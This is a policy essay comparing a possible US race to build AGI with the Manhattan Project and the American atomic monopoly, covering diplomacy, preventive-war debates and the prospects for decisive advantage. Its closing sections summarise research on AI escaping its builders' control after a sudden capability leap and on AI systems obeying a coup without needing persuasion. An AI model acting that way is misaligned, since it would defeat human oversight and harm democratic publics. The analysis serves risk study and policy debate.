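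A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because an AI company might learn about an incident days before its government does, and either government might prefer to keep quiet about a failure that revealed how advanced its models were.

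Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and a less specific one from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

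If Bessent's version is accurate, it extends an earlier agreement. On November 16, 2024, three days before the commission published its recommendation, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but does not explain what these are. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed how to define it. Without an agreed definition, the two governments will find it difficult to limit superintelligence.

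The dialogue is the nearest thing to arms control that either country has tried with AI. Arms control treaties normally limit something, such as the number of missiles, and let each side check that the other is complying, but the dialogue so far does neither. It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 to avoid starting a war by accident. The hotline limited nothing either, but the two countries signed their first treaty banning some nuclear tests less than two months later, so the dialogue's lack of limits doesn't rule out a later agreement on AI.

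Trump has given little sign of wanting more. On the day he met Xi, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), though he also said that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management. Days before the meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centers in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved, with another meeting expected in December.

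### Is China racing to build AGI?

Beijing gives the commission little standing. In July 2026, Kuiken led its first delegation to China in seven years and complained of a cold reception. Many of the meetings he had asked for never took place, so the commission has trouble asking people in China whether they are racing to build AGI. Guancha quotes Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, who thinks Beijing regards the commission as a participant in American policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, so letting technology executives speak frankly to its members would carry risks for little gain.

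In July 2026, Xi responded in general terms to American talk of winning, telling a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He offered to help poorer countries and praised open-source AI. The speech is weak evidence of what he intends, because a country that is behind has good reasons to favor sharing. American officials who talk about winning are also speaking partly for effect.

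In August 2025 China's cabinet set detailed targets for the "AI+" initiative, which the commission had mentioned in 2024. The cabinet wanted AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan sets targets for using AI throughout the economy but none for building AGI.

Nobody has identified any part of China's state support for AI that looks like a single project to build AGI. In January 2025 China created a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. The largest American companies have committed more than 80 times as much for 2026 alone. The fund is a small part of Chinese state support, which also reaches AI companies through chip subsidies, cheap power and local governments.

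Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's first goal, and days later Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also described AGI as his company's aim. This looks much like the American pattern, in which ambitious companies lead and the state helps. It would be odd to treat Alibaba's ambition as proof of a Chinese state race and OpenAI's as private enterprise, though the Chinese government can take control of a company much more easily than the American government can.

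Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. This openness is also hard to reconcile with a secret race. In a joint report on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that the releases were a deliberate Chinese strategy, supported by state money, to make the rest of the world dependent on Chinese AI.

In the report's foreword, the chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications companies whose cheap equipment spread through American networks before Washington decided it was dangerous. In that comparison, a company wins by selling a product that is cheap and good enough, even if another company invented the best one. A country trying to win this way has little need to reach AGI first, and an American crash program would not stop it. The committee's first recommendation is to build a competitive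 American open-weight alternative.

The committee also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, which is another reason to doubt that a faster American program would extend the US lead.

China may still have a larger ambition even though its developers release models openly. A company may publish its models while it is behind and stop once it is ahead, and it can keep its best model private. The committee thinks Chinese developers have already begun to make money from their popularity.

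Analysts disagree about how to interpret these actions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They think the United States should improve safety and avoid provoking a race. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how the city is putting AI into its industry and public services. It argued that AI that learns from the physical world could give China another route to AGI, which Americans might miss if they watch only the largest language models.

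The Georgetown argument is a useful warning, because "AI+" could be both an ordinary industrial policy and a path to AGI. But the evidence is open to interpretation, since robots in a Wuhan factory would look the same whether the government wanted AGI or cheaper cars. On the public evidence, Rendall and colleagues' description seems right, including the word "yet". China wants to lead in AI and supports companies that want AGI, but its government has not visibly organized a race to build it.

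### Has American talk changed Chinese policy?

Rendall and colleagues worry that American preparations could set off a security dilemma with China. It is hard to tell whether one has begun, because Chinese leaders rarely explain their decisions and American talk has coincided with American actions. China's push to make its own chips grew stronger after the United States restricted exports in October 2022, two years before the commission's recommendation. Beijing would have wanted its own chips by then even without American talk of a Manhattan Project.

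DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is another complication, because it showed Chinese officials that their companies could compete at the frontier and might have led them to take AGI more seriously whatever Americans were saying. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. This could be an early sign that Beijing had started to treat their knowledge as a military secret, or it could be an attempt to stop foreign rivals from hiring staff from a newly famous company.

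Stronger evidence would be a change in how the Chinese state organizes the work, such as merging the leading laboratories, reserving most of the country's best chips for one training run, or ordering companies to stop publishing their models. If the change came soon after an American announcement, with no new export controls or technical breakthrough around the same time, that would suggest the announcement had contributed. Internal documents citing American plans would be better evidence still, but historians usually get those decades later.

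Chinese analysts have the same problem with the United States. They can read a congressional commission's call for a race, a presidential order that compares itself to the Manhattan Project, and the announcement of a Super Intelligence Force. An analyst in Beijing who took these at face value could conclude that the American program already exists, a mistake much like Arthur Compton's about Germany. The new dialogue could help correct this mistake, because officials who compare how they test models before release are likely to learn something about what the other country is building and who is building it.

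## Did building the atomic bomb first bring a lasting advantage?

Whether the United States benefited from building the atomic bomb first depends on which benefit is meant, though advocates of an American race to AGI usually assume that it did. The bomb may have ended the war with Japan, and it may have given the United States bargaining power during its atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The evidence is weakest for lasting supremacy over rivals, which the strongest claims about first-mover advantage require.

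### Japan's surrender

By the summer of 1945 Japan was losing. American bombers had burned most of its large cities, and submarines and mines had cut off most of its imports. Its leaders still hoped that the Soviet Union, which had stayed neutral in the Pacific, would help them negotiate better terms. The Americans destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, and the Soviet Union declared war on August 8. On August 9, the Soviets invaded Japanese-held Manchuria and the Americans bombed Nagasaki. The six men who ran Japan's war split three to three over the terms for surrender. Emperor Hirohito broke the tie that night, and Japan announced its surrender on August 15.

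Historians disagree about whether the atomic bomb or the Soviet attack did more to make Japan surrender. Richard Frank and Sadao Asada credit the bomb. The Japanese army planned to make an invasion so bloody that Washington would offer better terms, and a weapon that could destroy a city from one aircraft suggested that the Americans might not need to invade. Asada adds that the bomb let the army accept defeat without admitting that its soldiers had failed. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended Japan's hope of Soviet mediation. Japan had already lost dozens of cities to ordinary bombing without surrendering, which supports his view.

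Gar Alperovitz argued in 1965 that the bomb was unnecessary and that President Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945, used it largely to intimidate the Soviet Union. Bernstein objected that many such studies left out Roosevelt, who had already assumed that the bomb was a legitimate weapon. On this view, Truman had little to decide, and impressing the Soviet Union was an added benefit of using the bomb.

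The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bomb, the Soviet attack or an invasion. Many of the survey's staff were airmen who wanted conventional bombing to get the credit. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how one of them, General Orvil Anderson, wrote a glowing report on the air campaign.

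The atomic bombings and the Soviet declaration of war came so close together that their effects probably can't be separated. The bomb probably shortened the war by weeks or perhaps months, which may have saved many lives. But the United States was already winning, and Japan's atomic program had not got far. The advantage came from having a bomb when the enemy had none. Even if a third country had tested one in 1944, the American bomb would have done the same damage to Hiroshima a year later.

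### Bargaining with very few bombs

The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to control the bomb. The armed forces also had trouble assembling the bombs and getting them to a target. The numbers were secret, so the Soviet Union could not count on American weakness. Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe write that the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive effects and expected to compensate with larger conventional forces until he had a bomb of his own.

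When the war ended, Soviet troops already occupied most of Eastern Europe. By early 1948 communist governments loyal to Moscow ran Poland, Romania, Hungary, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, despite American objections and while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs. Truman could have used the bomb to stop this only by threatening war against a recent ally over who governed countries like Poland, and the threat would not have been very believable. His secretary of state, James Byrnes, first took a hard line. By December 1945 he had noticed that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations, and he switched to proposing international control of atomic energy.

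The effect of the atomic monopoly is harder to judge in Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman supplied it by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the same type that had bombed Hiroshima, though these could not carry atomic weapons. Soviet forces never shot down the supply planes, and Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. The monopoly had not deterred him from starting the blockade. It may have discouraged him from going further, and many officials in Washington thought so, but he also had other reasons to avoid a war, three years after the last one had killed more than 20 million Soviet people.

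American generals also doubted how much the bomb could do. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the public's will, and might even unite people behind the government. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe. The United States therefore lacked a decisive strategic advantage even in the last months of its monopoly, when it had more bombs than ever before.

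### The Baruch Plan

A country with a temporary lead can try to bargain with it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr suggested this to Roosevelt in 1944, urging him to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate controls before a race began. Roosevelt mostly came away suspecting that Bohr was a security risk. But after Hiroshima the idea became respectable, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to work on international controls.

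The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, and David Lilienthal, who had run a government power company, to draft a proposal. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, led their consultants. They concluded that inspectors could never keep up with countries that could legally make bomb material, so no country should make it. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would give countries fuel for power stations after treating it so that nobody could use it in a bomb. People believed then that this was technically possible, but it is not. The authority would also spread its plants around the world so that, if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would be far ahead.

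Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American offer. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee and rewrote parts of the offer. On June 14, 1946, he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as the Carnegie Endowment recounts. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan.

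| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plants | The authority owns the mines and runs all dangerous work | The authority runs the dangerous work, while private companies can mine and refine | Countries keep them and exchange information |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in stages | The same, but a survey of Soviet resources comes first | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
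| Violators | A balance of plants protects the other countries | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each country punishes them under its own laws, and the veto stays |

Much of the argument was about the veto. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could block its decisions, and Baruch insisted that none of them should be able to block the punishment of a country that broke the treaty. His critics thought removing the veto would make little difference, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war however the Security Council voted, and a majority vote would not help if they were unwilling to fight.

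Moscow had better reasons to refuse. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining strength was that the Americans did not know how much uranium it had or how far its scientists had got. Baruch was asking it to reveal both at the start, after which the United States could withdraw and keep its bombs and factories. Inspectors would also have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit. The United States and its allies had a majority at the UN, so Soviet officials expected any international authority to be under American control in practice. On July 1, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, American forces began testing atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

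The Gromyko Plan was just as one-sided, since it would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Historians think Moscow did not expect Washington to accept it. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly to make the other look responsible for the failure. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

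Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for even a better offer to fail. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and hated the idea of foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep theirs too, because they relied on it to protect Europe after sending most of their soldiers home. Even with goodwill, any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that an agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two countries of roughly equal strength.

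They may be a little too sure about Stalin, since they admit that historians have much less material on the Soviet side. But their point about equal strength is important because it suggests that the monopoly itself was an obstacle to agreement. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until it had proof that nobody else was making any, and the Soviet Union did not want to provide that proof while it faced American bombs. The Baruch Plan is the nearest precedent for the deal Leopold Aschenbrenner wants to offer China, and its failure is discouraging.

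### Proposals for preventive war

The other way to use a temporary lead is to attack before it runs out. A country starts a preventive war because it expects to fight later on worse terms. In the title of an article on the nuclear balance between 1949 and 1954, the historian Marc Trachtenberg used the phrase "wasting asset" for the American lead, which lost value as the Soviet Union caught up. He has argued that the temptation to use the lead was much stronger than scholars once believed. In a discussion of his work by Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, Richard Betts notes that Trachtenberg had to change his own mind about this, but finds him a bit too sympathetic to the logic of preventive war.

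Several generals and some unexpected people favored a preventive war. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and sometime pacifist, told an audience that America should attack the Soviet Union before it got the bomb, because a war between two nuclear powers would be infinitely worse. George Eliot, a military analyst, wanted Washington to threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

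In a December 1947 report on the Bikini tests, a board that included several generals and admirals wrote that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense" and that the country should redefine aggression so that the president could strike first. Gentile found that the Joint Chiefs marked those paragraphs for Truman's attention and did not argue against them. Truman, who wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," never adopted the policy.

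The United States had many practical reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. It had too few bombs and did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were. An attack would probably have started a general war, in which the Soviet army would have occupied Western Europe for a year or more. The public had just finished one war and wanted the troops home. Many officials also saw no urgency, because they were confident the American monopoly would last. One war plan assumed it would continue until 1956, and some officials opposed spending money on equipment to detect a Soviet test.

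*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study written for the Pentagon, instead attributes American restraint mainly to a strong moral aversion to starting wars. The practical obstacles seem sufficient to explain it up to 1949. The moral aversion probably mattered more afterwards, when the American arsenal was growing quickly and the public had become more willing to consider a first strike. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy publicly proposed "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", and Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, recommended an attack on the Soviet Union in an interview. The Air Force removed him from his post. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman briefly considered a preventive strike after the Soviet hydrogen bomb test in 1953, but he had left office that January. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, raised the question but did not act on it.

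So the United States spent its four years of monopoly without trading the lead away or using it to stop its rival.

### The Franck Report and the Soviet bomb

Five weeks before the first test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Leo Szilard, warned the government that the American lead would be short. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) considered the ways the United States might stay ahead and rejected each of them. Secrecy would fail because the basic physics was common knowledge, and Soviet scientists had understood it well in 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and was almost certain to have some. American factories could make more and better bombs, but a larger arsenal would not protect American cities from a surprise attack.

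The Franck Report worked out what protection from atomic attack would require. It estimated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles, so the United States would be safe only if no area that size contained enough people and industry to be worth attacking. That meant breaking up the big cities. The report acknowledged how extreme this sounded, and presented it as the alternative to an international agreement.

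The Franck Report predicted that the nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The report therefore opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed first showing the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. For readers who thought international agreement was impossible, it argued that the United States should still keep the bomb hidden for as long as it could, because rivals would put less effort into a race while they were unsure whether such a weapon worked.

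James Franck, the chairman, took the report to Washington to give to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. People in Washington had joked that the Russians could not smuggle a bomb into America in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. The year before the test, Leslie Groves had written that Soviet industry was nowhere near capable of building a bomb and compared the Soviet Union and the United States to an oxcart and an automobile.

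Groves underestimated Soviet scientists and what their government was willing to spend. Soviet physicists had discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and they had a small project to build a bomb during the war. Afterwards Stalin gave the project almost unlimited resources, including prison labor. One historian estimates that it cost more than the American program. The Soviet Union also found more usable uranium than Groves had thought possible, some of it in the parts of Europe its army occupied.

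The Soviet Union also had good spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stalin decided to copy the American design instead of risking a new one, so the first Soviet bomb closely resembled the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Historians often guess that espionage saved a year or two. The US government also gave some help openly when, days after Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. Groves, who had enforced the project's secrecy, supported publication because he wanted to justify the money he had spent and mark out what people could safely discuss, and he didn't think the report would help Moscow much.

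The bombing of Hiroshima showed Soviet leaders that an atomic bomb was possible, more convincingly than any spy could have. Two weeks later, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of an all-out program. Beria's scientists also knew that at least two of the American methods of making bomb material worked. The United States had already made the mistakes of a first attempt, and its success gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry.

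### The hydrogen bomb

The United States learned of the Soviet test from radioactive dust that its aircraft collected. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, had cut military budgets deeply and for a while preferred to believe that a Soviet laboratory had blown up by accident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. Truman accepted the evidence and then had to decide whether to seek a new lead by building the hydrogen bomb, which fuses light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones and can be hundreds of times more powerful.

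In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. They thought it was too destructive to have much use except killing civilians, and that the United States could respond well enough to a Soviet hydrogen bomb with atomic bombs. Truman overruled them on January 31, 1950, because he was unwilling to let the Soviet Union have the hydrogen bomb first.

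The fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was better founded than the earlier fear of a German atomic bomb. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since at least 1948, so they might have continued even if the United States had held back. The United States won this race, but its lead was even shorter than with the atomic bomb. It tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, and it tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

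Being ahead did not make US officials feel safer. In early 1950, the United States had hundreds of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful at most. Paul Nitze, who led the strategy review that Truman had ordered along with the hydrogen bomb, still thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter about the strategy document of that name, which Nitze wrote. The world had more than 100 atomic bombs in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons ten years later, by Zaidi and Dafoe's count. By the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb an attack and still destroy the other, so a larger arsenal or an earlier start no longer gave either much advantage.

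### Why being first may still have mattered

None of this shows that coming second would have been harmless. Some of the things that stopped the United States from exploiting its monopoly, such as the shortage of bombs, would have stopped any country, but others would not have stopped Adolf Hitler. He did not have to worry about voters who wanted the troops home, and he had no aversion to starting wars. A few German bombs in 1944 could have destroyed London, or the ports from which the Allies were about to invade France. The Manhattan Project's scientists were right to think that the danger of a German bomb justified a great deal of effort, even though that danger turned out not to exist.

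A Soviet monopoly on the bomb after the war would have been dangerous in another way. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions after it demobilized, while the Western allies had fewer than 800,000 soldiers on the European continent. The American bomb partly made up for this difference. If Stalin had held the only bombs as well as the largest army, he could have pressed much harder on Berlin, Turkey or Iran, and Western governments would have struggled to resist him.

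Although the American monopoly was brief, it may also have had lasting effects. It allowed the United States to bring its soldiers home while still promising to defend Western Europe. Under that protection, European governments rebuilt their economies with American aid and in April 1949 joined the United States in NATO, an alliance that outlived the Soviet Union. If the bomb gave them the confidence to do this, the four-year monopoly shaped the following forty years. It is hard to say how much of this the bomb explains, since most American military planners in the late 1940s believed that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a war.

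Countries that built the bomb later also benefited. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and each gained much of the protection from attack that nuclear weapons can offer. Having the bomb mattered much more to them than whether others had built it first. The danger was that a hostile country might, for a time, be the only one with it.

The size of that danger depends on who would have built the bomb if the United States had not. Germany had stopped pursuing one in 1942. Without the American project, Soviet scientists would have had no Los Alamos designs to copy and no proof that a bomb could work, so the Soviet bomb would almost certainly have come later than 1949. It might still have come, because the British report that convinced Vannevar Bush in 1941 had also reached Moscow that autumn through a Soviet spy in London.

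## Would the first state to build AGI win?

The American atomic monopoly ended because the United States could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Some people expect AGI to be different, because it would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used that term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, had "complete world domination" in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a military version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

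1. AI systems become good enough to do AI research, and each generation helps to build the next one faster.
2. A country that gets there a few months before its rivals therefore gains what would normally be years of progress.
3. It turns that progress into weapons or defenses that its rivals cannot answer.
4. It uses them to stop anyone else from catching up.

### How months could become years

If AI made research ten times faster, a country that started nine months before its rival would do seven and a half years' worth of work, at the old pace, before the rival began. Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could produce a similar speedup, fitting about ten years of progress in algorithms into a year or less. To show what such a lead could do in a war, he points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft routed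 Iraq's army and lost about 300 soldiers.

Bostrom is less definite, because he thinks the result depends on how fast the jump to superintelligence is. If the jump took days or weeks, two projects would probably not go through it at the same time, and the leader could get far ahead. If it took decades, several projects would advance together and none would dominate.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI may have begun to speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this are arguably already visible, because AI companies rely so heavily on AI agents to write code. They also cite a new benchmark that tests whether agents can carry out the later stages of training another model. But faster programming may not make research as a whole much faster, because researchers still have to wait for chips and the results of large training runs, and each improvement may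 be harder to find than the last. In a 2023 opinion survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

The American lead over China in AI seems to have shrunk since 2024. The commission quoted a lead of one to two years, and the US government recently put it at about nine months, though both figures are rough. A nine-month lead would not decide a war if AI progressed at an ordinary pace. It would matter greatly only if research sped up sharply while the United States was still ahead.

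### Can the leader stay ahead?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. To dominate, the leader therefore needs either a single transformative step or a very large gap, and its rivals have several ways to keep the gap small.

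Rivals can steal the first state's model, since AI companies' security is too weak to stop a determined major power. A country that copied a model just as it began to speed up research could soon speed up its own research too, provided it had enough chips. Rivals can also train their own systems on the leading model's answers. And if each advance takes more resources than the last, it is easier to follow than to lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI-designed algorithms might break this pattern, since a better system could find still better methods without more hardware.

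A rival that could not keep up might attack the leader's data centers instead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that AI gives a government a decisive advantage only while the government controls it. An explosion in capabilities would give the leading country its biggest lead but would leave its researchers the least time to check what they had built, so the country would be less sure of controlling it.

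### From research to weapons

An AI system might design an excellent missile defense within hours, but a state would still have to build the radars and interceptors. The Manhattan Project had a similar problem, since its physicists knew in principle how to make a bomb well before its factories had produced enough fissile material for one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which suggests that military strength depends heavily on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so AI may be able to plan factories much faster than it can build them. A slow build-up would also give rivals time to notice and respond.

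Cyberweapons are the main exception, because software doesn't need a factory. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a possible "wonder weapon" that could get past every cyber defense and shut down an enemy's command systems. It repeats a comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, but even that victory owed less to technology than the comparison implies, because smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped the Spanish.

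In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) expects AGI to bring real military advantages, but thinks they are easy to overstate and that being first will matter less than it seems. This is probably right for conventional forces, but it is harder to say whether AGI could overcome nuclear weapons.

### Fearon's doubt

The political scientist James Fearon argues that the first state to build AGI almost certainly could not win. His chapter appears alongside those of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

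Fearon starts from the fact that a country is very dangerous to invade as long as it can destroy some of the invader's cities, even if it can't win the war. To dominate such a country, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of those it fired. The attacker could never rehearse this against the real target, and could lose a city through one mistake. Even without AGI, the defender has many cheap ways to make the attacker's job harder, such as using decoys, moving its launchers at random, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or hiding bombs in the attacker's cities in advance.

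Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue in an interview with 80,000 Hours that even a 95% effective first strike on China's roughly 600 warheads would leave about 30, and that no American president would accept losing 30 cities in order to win. But they also say that if AI did undermine deterrence, one state could become unrivaled. An article in Lawfare concludes that nuclear deterrence is a more important part of the AGI race than AGI itself.

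Very fast AI progress might give one state a temporary military advantage. Suppose American AI learned to find every Chinese submarine, and China needed six months to learn how to hide them again. The United States would gain control over China only if it attacked, or credibly threatened to, within those six months, and it would be relying on a system never tried in a nuclear war. It never took that risk against the Soviet Union, even when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

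Rendall and colleagues are less reassured. They compare people guessing how a superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon is skeptical of arguments about something nobody can yet conceive of, and they reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They are right that nobody can rule out such a threat, but a weapon nobody can describe is a weak basis for an immediate crash program, especially one that rivals might fight to stop.

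Even if Fearon is right about the technology, he may be wrong to feel reassured. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders thought that an American system was about to disable their missiles, they might attack even if the system could not do it.

Fearon expects states to spend heavily on restoring any deterrent that AI weakens, which would bring its own dangers. He is more concerned that individuals and small groups could use AGI to make biological weapons or to turn a society against itself. Being the first to build AGI would give a country little protection from either threat.

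### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead accept the advocates' premises and ask what follows. They think the case for racing relies on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They discuss superintelligence rather than AGI because AGI might help a country mainly by spreading through its economy, in which case building it first would matter less.

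If both assumptions are true, they argue, an American project would run into three dangers, one after another.

A superintelligence that could defeat nuclear deterrence would threaten the survival of China and Russia, so both would have a strong reason to stop the United States from finishing one. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might try a cyberattack, a conventional strike on data centers and chip factories, or even a small nuclear strike, hoping that Washington would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which direct military conflict was a regular outcome for the countries that fell behind.

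The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but rivals could hardly miss the construction and the electricity use. Rivals might also hold off attacking because they expected to win, but that would mean a very close race, with no spare time for safety. If spies can steal the work, the United States loses its lead, but securing the work against them makes an attack more tempting.

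An AI system that could beat the world's armies could also beat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman think a sudden leap in AI would make losing control more likely than gradual progress would. A decisive advantage probably requires such a leap, because slow improvement would give other countries time to respond. After a leap, methods that kept weaker systems under control might stop working, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the overall risk.

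Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that hurrying makes this worse, because if a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Companies already face a milder version of this pressure. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, noted in 2025 that outside testers were getting days or weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that part of the change came from better testing, but adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each stated in a policy that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did so. OpenAI's recent delay showed that companies can still choose caution.

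Winning the race could end democracy in the United States. Whoever controlled the system, perhaps a company, the head of the project or a few security officials, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. People planning a coup normally have to persuade soldiers to join them, but an AI system might obey without persuasion. A race would also make it harder for Congress and the public to prevent a seizure of power, because the project would be fast and secret.

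Katzke and Futerman go a little far in suggesting that superintelligence may be incompatible with democracy. American democracy has survived eighty years of presidents who could destroy whole countries. But an AI system might be very good at spying on voters and arresting opponents, for which nuclear weapons are useless. This danger is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because his main reason for racing is to save the world from dictatorship.

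The argument is most effective against people who, like Aschenbrenner, believe that superintelligence would be decisive. If they dismissed the dangers by saying it would be less powerful, they would lose their reason to race. The argument is less effective against Michael Kuiken, who persuaded the commission to recommend a crash program and never claimed that AGI would let the United States dominate the world. Someone who expects a large but limited advantage can reasonably want American companies to stay ahead, though this hardly justifies an emergency effort.

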